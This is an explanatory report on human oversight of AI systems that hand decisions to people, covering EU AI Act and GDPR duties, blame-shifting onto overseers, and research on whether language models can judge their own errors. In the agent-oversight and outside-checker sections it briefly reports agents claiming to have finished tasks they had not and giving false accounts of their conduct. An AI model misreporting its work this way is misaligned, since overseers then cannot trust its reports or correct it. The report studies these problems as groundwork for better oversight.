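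Agents make the line harder to draw because their behaviour can shift during use without anyone changing a setting. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift.

When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a condition would take on all of a provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them.

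Information can be scarce even when everyone follows the rules. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank on a recruitment system that uses another company's language model without fine-tuning it. They found that the company building such a system may not be able to get the evidence it needs from the model's supplier. The deployer's recruiters depend on that company, so they may struggle to oversee the system meaningfully.

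### Which records must survive

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while they run. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a meaningful explanation from the deployer.

Six months is a short time for a dispute over a job. If the employer kept its logs only for the minimum period, they might be gone when an applicant complained after eight months. The rules are also vague about what the logs must contain. Article 12 lists specific contents, including who verified each result, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, the rules do not expressly require a record of the model's confidence, its reason for keeping or handing over a case, or whether the overseer agreed with it. An employer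 would need all of these to reconstruct a decision.

### What applies now

Almost none of this is in force yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

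| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, on solely automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 4, on staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025, weakened on 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act Article 50, on telling people about AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 12, 14, 25 and 26, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
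| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market | 2 August 2030 |

The law firm COBALT stresses that the delay didn't extend to the transparency duties in Article 50. But Article 50 doesn't give anyone the power to override anything. Article 4 is the closest the Act currently comes to a duty to prepare overseers, and since July it has required organisations only to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. They don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

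Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start will remain exempt unless its design changes significantly. An employer could therefore run an old screening system for years without giving anyone the power to override it. Adding a handover to a person after December 2027 might bring the whole system under the Act, which gives the employer a reason not to add one.

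### The older rule in the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22, though the Commission proposed changes to it separately in November 2025.

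The two laws call for different kinds of human involvement, which Baum and Laux (2026) compare to a gate and a switch in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A gate keeps a computer from acting until a person approves, while a switch lets it act unless a person vetoes it within a set time. Lawyers commonly read Article 22 as requiring a gate, because a decision that no person contributed to is solely automated. Article 14 requires a switch, since the system may run by itself as long as somebody can step in.

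If a hiring model uses a confidence threshold, a recruiter must review the applications where its confidence falls below the threshold before they proceed, and the rest go through without review. The confident rejections therefore look like solely automated decisions under the GDPR, and the employer needs an exception to cover them. In effect, applicants get human review automatically only when the model's confidence is low, and the others have to ask for it.

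Hiring may still involve an automated decision even if a recruiter makes the final choice among the shortlisted candidates. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The same reasoning could apply to a model's score for a job applicant if the employer relies heavily on it.

### Does a self-triggered handover meet Article 14?

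Suppose the employer receives 1,000 applications. The model decides 700 and hands 300 to a recruiter, who may overrule it on any of those 300. But Article 14 requires the ability to override "in any particular situation", and here the model chooses which applications go to the recruiter. If the recruiter can't open the other 700, the arrangement probably fails that requirement.

It is also a poor way to monitor the model. The recruiter learns how the model behaves when it is unsure but nothing about its confident mistakes, which a handover can't catch. The recruiter may also come to take the absence of a handover as a sign that nothing is wrong, which is a less obvious form of automation bias.

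A better confidence signal wouldn't fix this, but a few additions to the harness might. The recruiter could have access to every application, the power to reopen any decision, a way to stop the system, and a random sample of the cases the model didn't hand over. If 35 of the 700 decisions were wrong, a random sample of 70 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time, and three or four on average. If only seven were wrong, the chance of including at least one would fall to about 52%, so sampling reveals common faults much more reliably than rare ones. It also works only if the recruiter recognises the errors, which overseers may not always do.

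No court has settled this, because the duties don't apply yet. A provider could cite the words "as appropriate and proportionate" to argue that full access is unnecessary in a low-stakes setting. Baum and colleagues argue that oversight can fit Article 14 even if a person sets the conditions for handover in advance and steps in only when one is met.

The Commission seems to care more about whether a person has real power over a system's output than whether a person is present. Under its draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as described in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of that class if the person can't in fact overturn the output.

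### The moral crumple zone

The objection is that the overseer may end up mainly as somebody to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named the problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly take the moral and legal blame for a failure, despite having had only limited control, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

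Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. The accident became publicly known as a case of operator error, although the panel had misled the operators.

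Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, flying by hand at night with unreliable readings, put the plane into a stall from which it never recovered. The autopilot did what a handover system should do by giving control to people when it could no longer rely on its inputs. But the crew had to take over in a confusing emergency, and years of flying with automation had given them little practice at high-altitude manual flight.

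Elish picked these two accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how common it is. The operators in both cases made serious mistakes, and the official inquiry into Three Mile Island also criticised the plant's owner, its suppliers and the regulator. Her claim still holds, because it is about how much of the blame falls on the operator and doesn't require the operator to be innocent.

The employer's recruiter is in a similar position. Reading 300 applications in an eight-hour day leaves 96 seconds for each, and these are the hard cases, since the model has already handled the ones that were easy for it. Because the recruiter can override the model, the employer can blame them for accepting a wrong suggestion or for rejecting a right one, and the log records the decision under the recruiter's name.

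### The charge of humanwashing

Elish's argument is about what happens after a failure. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules also do damage beforehand. Green reviewed 41 such policies and found that they assume, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the policies offer a false sense of security. They can also "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms", because an agency that would struggle to justify using an algorithm alone can point to the official who checks it.

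Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the charge to companies and commentators. They compare humanwashing to greenwashing, and use the term for language about human involvement that puts a system in the best possible light without explaining what the human does. They mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop". It makes sense for a remotely controlled robot, whose sensors send information to a person who sends commands back. They argue that systems that rank or approve people usually have no such return path, so readers learn little from the phrase about whether anyone can change the result.

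Wilson and colleagues also identify a legal incentive. Some GDPR protections apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation that gives a person even a nominal role can claim that those protections don't apply. UK regulators insist that the person's input must be meaningful, but an applicant can't easily find out whether it was.

The paper is a short argument and does not count the systems that mislead people in this way. As a next step, Wilson and colleagues propose surveying overseers and observing them at work, including how often they override the system. Override rates would need careful interpretation, because a recruiter who almost never overrides the model might be approving its recommendations without scrutiny or might be working with a very good model.

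### Putting duties on the organisation

One reply is that the AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, and the employee who reviews the cases is normally neither. If the employer gives the recruiter 96 seconds per application and no authority to depart from the model's ranking, the employer is in breach of Article 26. The law could therefore shift blame back towards the organisation that designed the job.

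It is unclear how much pressure Article 26 puts on employers. It sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures, and an employer would no doubt rely on that. The Act also does not prevent the employer from disciplining the recruiter.

Green's own proposal would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency would then have to let the public review that justification before going ahead. This answers the objection better than a duty to assign competent staff, because the organisation can't rely on a person's presence until it has tested what that person contributes. A deployer could start by mixing applications with known errors into the recruiter's queue and counting how many the recruiter catches.

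### Deciding before the agent acts

Reviewing decisions one by one works poorly for agents, because the harm may come from many decisions together. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a small office shop that Anthropic had its model Claude run in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who pressed for them, and lost money over the month. In a later version at the *Wall Street Journal*, Claude gave away a PlayStation 5 and lost more than $1,000. A manager could have overridden any one of these decisions, but to prevent the overall losses, someone would have had to set limits on prices and discounts or notice the trend.

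Baum and colleagues propose that people do more of this work in advance. The person who delegates a task, whom they call the principal, writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it in unclear cases, and when it must hand control back. Triggers for a handover can include low confidence, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes, or signs that the agent's behaviour is drifting. The principal then inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions.

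Their example is an agent that manages email for a professor who heads a research group. It declines meetings when the calendar is full, and each refusal is reasonable. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students, because students tend to write at short notice. A confidence threshold would never trigger, since the agent is right about the calendar every time. The professor would notice only by looking at the whole week's refusals, and could then tell the agent to protect time for students.

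This depends on changing the agent's behaviour quickly. Baum and colleagues note that the cycle can't work if every revision needs full retraining, so methods that don't change the weights suit it well. The changes also have to take effect reliably, and there is some reason to doubt that they would in current agents. Baum and colleagues cite a live test by Natalie Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't. Baum and colleagues argue that the principal should put off using a system that can't meet the conditions for planned oversight.

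Baum and colleagues also propose a different kind of responsibility, in which the principal must explain and justify the instructions after any harm, even when the principal isn't to blame. This avoids the responsibility gap because the duty applies even if the principal couldn't have foreseen the particular message that went wrong. The proposal could still create a new crumple zone for a manager who accepted a vendor's default settings and now has to justify them. They reply that the provider and the deployer keep their own duties, so several parties may have to answer for the same harm.

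### Supervising instead of approving

An organization can also protect overseers by having them supervise the whole system, with the power to intervene, instead of approving each decision. A recruiter who approves every rejection is a direct cause of each one. A supervisor who monitors the system has to be alert and able to intervene, but hasn't personally approved 1,000 separate decisions. The supervisor can also spend time looking for patterns that someone reading one application at a time would miss, such as how often the model rejects people with career breaks.

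Baum and Laux point out that supervision is also limited when a system acts too fast for anyone to step in, as when a car brakes in an emergency. A person can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand but can't correct a particular stop. A supervisor doesn't approve the confident rejections before they take effect, so the employer would still need a GDPR exception.

Baum and Laux also warn that one person may hold both roles, and they treat this as a problem for designers to solve. A recruiter who has spent the day deciding cases the model handed over may be a poor judge of the system as a whole, and has a personal stake in how those decisions look. The employer could have one recruiter decide the 300 applications the model handed over, and have a colleague with the authority to stop the system read the random sample from the other 700. At the same 96 seconds each, that sample of 70 would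 take the colleague just under two hours.

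## Do language models know when they are wrong?

Reviewing a random sample of a model's decisions turns up errors whether or not the model showed any sign of doubt. The other safeguards (CLEAR's entropy test, a confidence threshold and training a model to ask for help) can work only if the model's words, probabilities or internal states tend to differ between its right and wrong answers.

### Measuring self-assessment

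AUROC, the usual measure of how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. A deployer may find it easier to think about accuracy on the questions the model answers itself instead of handing to people. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, calculated this for small open models answering 5,000 trivia questions, using token probabilities as the confidence signal. Gemma 2 got 62.7% of all the questions right, and 80.1% of the half it was most confident about. Llama 3 was less accurate overall, at 58.4%, but got 82.8% of its most confident half right. A deployer with enough staff to handle the other half would make fewer errors with Llama 3.

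Both measures depend on how good the model is at the task as well as on how well its confidence tracks its errors. Psychologists use a ratio, meta-d′/d′, to separate the two. It suits tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it also calls positive. Then

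d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A hit rate of 84% gives 1 and a false-alarm rate of 16% gives −1, so d′ is 2. A model that couldn't tell the sentences apart would have a d′ of 0.

Meta-d′, which is calculated from the confidence ratings, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce ratings like the model's, if the observer's ratings used all the evidence behind its answers. When the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, the model's ratings use all the evidence that went into its answers. A ratio below 1 means that the ratings miss some of that evidence, and a ratio above 1 means that they use information that the answers didn't. For example, a model with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.3 has a ratio of 0.65. It gets about 84% of the sentences right, but its confidence is only as informative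 as that of an ideal observer who gets 74% right.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports the ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the", with at least 10,000 sentences per task. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so every model lost some of the evidence when judging its own answers. AUROC rose and fell with d′ (the correlation was 0.9), so it partly measured how easy the task was. The two measures disagreed when comparing DeepSeek judging sentiment with Mistral telling speech from writing, since DeepSeek had the higher AUROC but Mistral had the higher ratio.

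An insurer deciding which claims to send to staff should care more about AUROC and accuracy on the kept cases, because they determine how many errors get through. The ratio is more useful to a developer. If it is close to 1, better self-monitoring can improve results very little, and only a more accurate model will help.

The ratio doesn't suit open-ended questions, which offer no choice between two answers. Cacioli used it for the trivia questions in an earlier version of the paper but dropped it because the calculation gave values close to 1 whatever the model did. The replacement measures what share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right the confidence score removes, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The four models scored between 0.15 and 0.30.

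Cacioli also had to correct the marking, because the program that compared each answer with a list of accepted ones often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. People checked a sample and found that the program had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. With better marking, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four models to the third. The apparent tendency of less accurate models to judge themselves better weakened on the trivia questions and vanished on a second set. The survey by Liu and colleagues repeats the earlier version's claim that AUROC and the ratio rank the models in opposite orders. In the corrected version, AUROC and the new measure rank them identically.

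A deployer that marks its own records automatically could make the same mistake and might then choose the wrong model or threshold.

### Better than chance, but uneven

Models' ability to judge their own answers is usually better than chance, but Liu and colleagues conclude that it is generally weak to moderate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to solve. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they knew an answer and compared the probability they gave to "Yes" with their actual answers. The AUROC was above 0.5 (chance) even before any training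 for this task, though one model reached only 0.601. Training raised all the models to about 0.75.

Overconfidence is the more persistent fault, and models also acted overconfidently when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju let them choose whether to hand over control. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Trent Cash and colleagues in which people adjusted their confidence after seeing how they had performed, but language models struggled to. In another study in the survey, two models debated each other and both were highly confident of winning.

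An average over many subjects can hide poor self-monitoring in one of them. All four models that Cacioli tested were worst at judging their own answers on science and technology. Gemma's confidence removed 28% of the uncertainty about whether its answers were right on popular culture, but only 8% on science. An organisation that tested Gemma on general trivia would therefore trust its confidence in scientific answers too much.

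Long reasoning can make models more accurate but worse at telling which of their answers are right. Ruixin Sha and colleagues found this in experiments summarised by Liu and colleagues, and in some model families the smallest reasoning model was the best judge of its own work. Sha and colleagues think that a long series of steps is harder for a model to assess. Their tasks all involved manipulating digits, so the effect may not extend to medical or legal questions. Some reasoning does help, since *Beyond Calibration* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its chances on maths problems far better after solving them than before. Both results could hold if attempting a problem improves self-assessment and extra length then adds confusion.

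The way a harness asks for confidence also affects how informative the ratings are, and it is easy to change. Yuyang Dai found that more than three-quarters of models' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three numbers. According to Liu and colleagues, a scale from 0 to 20 consistently gave more informative ratings.

### Does the signal change what the model does?

A model can produce a useful confidence signal and then not use it. Liu and colleagues cite work by Haoxi Li and colleagues on reasoning models whose internal states contained information about how hard a problem was. The models often failed to adapt their approach to the difficulty, which in Nelson and Narens's terms is monitoring without control.

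In *MEDLEY-BENCH*, Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026) tested how 35 models revise their own analyses. Each model analysed 130 difficult cases, from medical diagnosis to code review, most of which had no single right answer. It revised each analysis using a self-review checklist, then again after seeing the views of eight other AI systems and a summary of their consensus. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at evaluating reasoning but no better at controlling their own.

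Their published scores support only part of this. From GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.4, the evaluation score rose from 46.3 to 67.5, and the control score rose almost as much, from 62.1 to 82.3. The Gemma models show a similar pattern. A separate score for how well a model updated its own analysis did not improve, at 54.2 for GPT-4.1 nano and 53.7 for GPT-5.4.

Models revised 37% of their claims on average without the checklist and 96% with it. The checklist asked them three questions, about their weakest claim, the best counter-argument and any contradictions. A model that changes nearly everything on request isn't using its confidence to decide what to change. The cases were ambiguous, so many of the claims may have deserved a second look, but that doesn't explain why the revision rate depended so much on the wording of the request.

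The benchmark also tested whether models followed arguments or confidence figures. Abtahi and colleagues reversed the confidence figures in the consensus summary and left the other systems' arguments unchanged. This barely affected the scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, but it shifted the score of Mistral Small 3.1 by 11.6 points. A model like Mistral Small may therefore revise a sound answer because of a misleading number. These results don't measure whether confidence matches accuracy, since most of the cases had no correct answer.

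The evidence of control is better when the prompt states what is at risk. In their second experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two possible answers was high-risk. The models generally became more reluctant to give that answer, and GPT-5 did so in every task.

Reluctance alone doesn't show that a model used its uncertainty, because it could have switched some answers at random. The effect on d′ helps to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, which gives a d′ of 2, and then switches enough positive answers to lower its hit rate to 66%. If it switched them at random, its false-alarm rate would fall only to about 13% and d′ would drop to about 1.6. If it switched the ones it was least sure of, its false-alarm rate would fall to about 6% and d′ would stay at 2. In 23 of the 27 comparisons that Servajean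 and Servajean made, d′ showed no clear change, which suggests that the models mostly switched doubtful answers. But these were simple judgements about single sentences, and the models were told exactly which mistake to avoid.

### The dispute over introspection

A model's confidence can track its errors even if the model has no access to its own workings. Questions about obscure people are harder than questions about famous ones, so a model would often be justified in lowering its confidence when a name is rare. Anyone who read the question could apply the same rule. Introspection, in the sense that researchers dispute, requires the model to detect something about its own internal states and report it.

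The dispute has a practical side. If models can introspect, their self-reports might reveal errors that no outside checker could find.

Li Ji-An and colleagues argued in 2025 that models can monitor and control some of their internal activations. They gave a model short first-person sentences, some describing a wrong, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her, and others not, such as telling her that you love her. They split the sentences into two groups based on the model's activations along a chosen direction. After seeing some sentences labelled by group in its prompt, the model predicted the group for new ones better than chance. It could also shift its activations along that direction to some extent when instructed to.

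Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model may have worked out the labels from the sentences. For example, if the direction separates wrongs from harmless acts, a model can sort the sentences by meaning without consulting its activations. The missing requirement, which they call privileged access, is that the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce.

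They tested this by scrambling the labels before choosing the direction, so that the direction no longer corresponded to anything in the sentences. Accuracy fell almost to what the model would have scored by always naming the larger group. For directions chosen by a method that needs no labels, they trained simple classifiers on the word representations that enter the model, before any processing. These classifiers did as well as the model or better.

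This shows that introspection isn't needed to explain the original result, but it doesn't show that introspection is absent. According to Liu and colleagues, Li Ji-An's team found that models could report only a small part of their activations and did better with directions that had a clear meaning. A model with that limited ability would also fail on a scrambled direction. But a reader can usually predict the directions with a clear meaning from the text, so it is hard to tell limited introspection from prediction based on the text with this kind of experiment.

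Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a study of conflicting beliefs, where the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training (for example, implying that the capital of France is Rome). Other researchers had measured which belief dominated inside Llama 3 70B, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. The model was right 46% of the time on one version of the task, while a simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" from the prompt scored 50%.

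A different test changes the model's activations directly. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a particular concept to the activations of Claude models, and the models sometimes detected the change. This satisfies the requirement of privileged access, because the prompt contains no evidence of the change. But Singh and colleagues point out that a model could be detecting only that something was unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations directly. Four open models often reported tampering anyway. Singh and colleagues didn't have access to the Claude models in Lindsey's study, so their objection applies to those models only by analogy.

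Singh and colleagues add the condition that the report must come from a representation of the model's own state, which they call second-order computation. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large. This would not count as introspection even if the rule were accurate every time. By this standard, test scores alone could not prove introspection, and researchers would also need evidence about how the model produces its reports.

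*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition and reaches a more positive conclusion. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour without working through the task first. In one task, the model names the fifth word of the answer it would give. In another, it says which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. In a third, it sees one of its own answers and picks which of five similar questions produced it. Ten models took the tests, and each also tried to predict the others. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021; a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 50).

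That is better evidence of privileged access than the labelling experiments, because the other models saw the same input, but it doesn't meet the second-order condition. Singh and colleagues note that a model can predict its own behaviour by running through the same computation, much as a person might predict their answer to a sum by doing the sum. Naphade and colleagues' own training experiment also suggests a simple mechanism. They trained a small model to begin its answers to certain prompts with particular words, and it became better at predicting its first word, although nobody had trained it to do that.

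A model can also predict its own answer without being able to tell whether that answer is right. If the insurer's model misreads a policy exclusion the same way every time, it could predict its decision perfectly and still settle the claim wrongly. Even a perfect score on Introspect-Bench would therefore leave a deployer unsure which cases to hand over to a person.

Servajean and Servajean set the dispute aside and ask only whether confidence predicts correctness. That seems right for choosing a threshold, but the dispute matters when a deployer must choose between a model's self-report and some other check. Singh and colleagues describe a standard, proposed by Siyuan Song and colleagues, that fits this choice well. A self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with no more computation.

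### What the medical tests found

Several of these abilities have been tested most closely in medicine. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) built MetaMedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Some have no correct option, and others can't be answered because they are malformed or concern something fictional. All twelve models tested had serious weaknesses, and they consistently gave confident answers when the correct option was absent.

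Those models are now old. In May 2026, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* reported results on 1,373 MetaMedQA questions for GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. Each model gave an answer, a confidence score and a judgement of whether it needed more information.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
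| Calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC of the confidence score | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers spotted | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 did better on every measure, so the conclusion that models lack these abilities no longer holds in its original form. Its average confidence was about six points above its accuracy, compared with 23 points for GPT-4.1 nano. But it still missed about a third of the missing answers and about 44% of the unanswerable questions.

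The table also suggests that these are separate abilities. GPT-4.1 nano was better at recognising unanswerable questions than at spotting missing answers, and the opposite was true of GPT-5.5. If both tasks relied on a single ability, the order would probably have been the same for both models. A model has to reject every option to spot a missing answer, but it has to find the fault in the question itself to recognise an unanswerable one. Ranking requires neither, since a model can pick an option every time and still rank its answers well if it is less confident about the wrong ones.

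A confidence threshold relies only on the model's ability to rank its answers. Suppose a patient's message leaves out which drug they are taking, and the model drafts advice with 90% confidence. A threshold of 75% lets the advice through, even if the model ranks its other answers well. The threshold would stop the advice if the model had low confidence in it, but GPT-5.5's wrong answers still had high average confidence. A hospital would have to test the other two abilities directly, for example by removing a necessary detail from some old messages and counting how often the model notices.

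Results also vary widely between medical tests. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) ran GPT models on 135 questions and computed AUROC from the 108 on which they had to choose an answer. GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.873 on those 108, compared with 0.582 on MetaMedQA.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Wrong answers out of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 0.919 | 6 |
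| GPT-4.1 nano | 94.4% | 0.873 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.3% | 0.786 | 4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.3% | 0.644 | 31 |

AUROC didn't rise steadily with the model's capability, but the order is weak evidence because some models made very few mistakes (last column). GPT-4.1 mini made only four, so one made with high confidence could lower its AUROC by as much as 0.25. GPT-5.5 also took the test but has no AUROC, presumably because it made no mistakes. As models improve, tests like this one need harder questions or far more of them to measure self-assessment.

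In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested confidence signals in ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 medical specialties. Agreement among ten repeated answers, measured by semantic entropy, was the best signal overall and worked well even in a model with 3 billion weights. Signals based on token probabilities mostly did badly, both at ranking right answers above wrong ones and at calibration. Models trained for reasoning or on medical text didn't consistently have better confidence signals than general models, although the reasoning models were often the most accurate.

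Both ranking and calibration varied with the specialty and the type of question, such as diagnosis or treatment, and accuracy varied even more. DeepSeek-R1 70B got 93% of the clinical psychology questions right and 31% of those on speech and language pathology, where guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. A single threshold based on a hospital's average results could therefore work for the psychology department but not for speech therapy. To set a threshold for each department, the hospital would need marked answers from each one, and a small department might take months to produce enough of them.

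### Against an outside checker

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had also given false accounts of their own conduct, so a model's self-report can't be the only record of what it did. The obvious alternative is an outside checker, such as another model or a small program trained on past mistakes, that reads the case and the answer without access to the first model's confidence or internal states.

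Some earlier results favour the outside checker. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2's answers better than LLaMA-2 did, and Tsui found that models were far more likely to correct an error in the user's message than the same error in their own reply. But Naphade and colleagues found that models predict themselves better than others predict them. These experiments used different models and tasks, and two of them didn't test mistakes that models make naturally in use.

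Running the model's own signal and an outside checker on the same deployed cases would settle which is better at finding wrong answers. A hospital could, for example, take 2,000 patient messages that its model has already answered and have clinicians mark each answer right or wrong without seeing any scores. The model's signal and the outside checker would then each select 400 answers to hand over to people. Both should use the same amount of computation, because a model that answers each message ten times would otherwise have an unfair advantage over a checker that reads each case once.

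The hospital can count how many of the wrong answers each method catches. Suppose 200 answers are wrong, and the model's own signal catches 120 of them while the checker catches 140. The overlap matters as much as the totals. If the checker caught the same 120 errors and 20 more, the hospital could ignore the model's signal. If the model's signal caught 40 errors that the checker missed, the two together would catch 180, but the hospital would have to review more than 400 answers or raise the threshold for flagging in both methods. It could test the two together on another set of messages, with the number of answers reviewed fixed at 400.

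Real messages are better than exam questions for this purpose because they leave out details the way patients do. The hospital also needs a lot of them, because with only 200 messages and 20 errors, a result of 12 against 14 could easily be luck. At three minutes each, marking all 2,000 answers would take clinicians 100 hours. The result would hold only for that model, that checker and that hospital's patients.

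## Do people improve the outcome when control reaches them?

That test would treat the clinicians' marks as the truth. In everyday use, the people who receive handovers make mistakes of their own, and a handover improves the outcome only if the person does better on that case than the model would have. In terms of accuracy,

gain = share of cases handed over × (person's accuracy − model's accuracy)

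where both accuracies refer only to the cases handed over. A hospital may know that its nurses answer 95% of all messages correctly, but the messages that confuse the model may confuse the nurses too.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. It used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers.

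Both reviews report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. At a g of 0.5, the average member of the better group outscores about 69% of the other group.

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two working alone. The −0.35 figure comes from only 171 results, because few of the newer experiments tested the AI by itself. Still, both reviews show the same pattern, and they cover almost entirely different experiments.

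In the 2024 review, the outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team in the review ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's predictions, still below the AI. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

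These results don't transfer directly to handover, because in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. A handover system sends people only the cases where the model is weakest, which should favour the people. Suppose the 73% model handed over the fifth of cases it was least sure of, and would have got half of those right. If people identified the handed-over birds with their usual 81% accuracy, overall accuracy would rise by about 6 points to 79%. With the hotel reviews, where people were 55% accurate, it would rise by 1 point. If people also found the handed-over reviews harder and got only half of them right, overall accuracy would not improve.

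The 79% is also well below the 90% that people reached when they saw every bird along with the AI's prediction. Handover saves labour, but when people are more accurate than the model, it stops them from catching the model's confident mistakes.

The experiments closest to handover gave people and AI different parts of a task. The 2024 review found only three, with an average gain too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better results, compared with both people alone and whichever of people or AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

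### What an overseer needs

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three increasingly demanding aims for human oversight, using a framework that grew out of a 2025 Dagstuhl computer science seminar. A person can take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, can detect and override its errors, or can work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Even taking over requires the person to understand the situation when they receive control, so a capable person who lacks that understanding may fail to improve the outcome or may make it worse.

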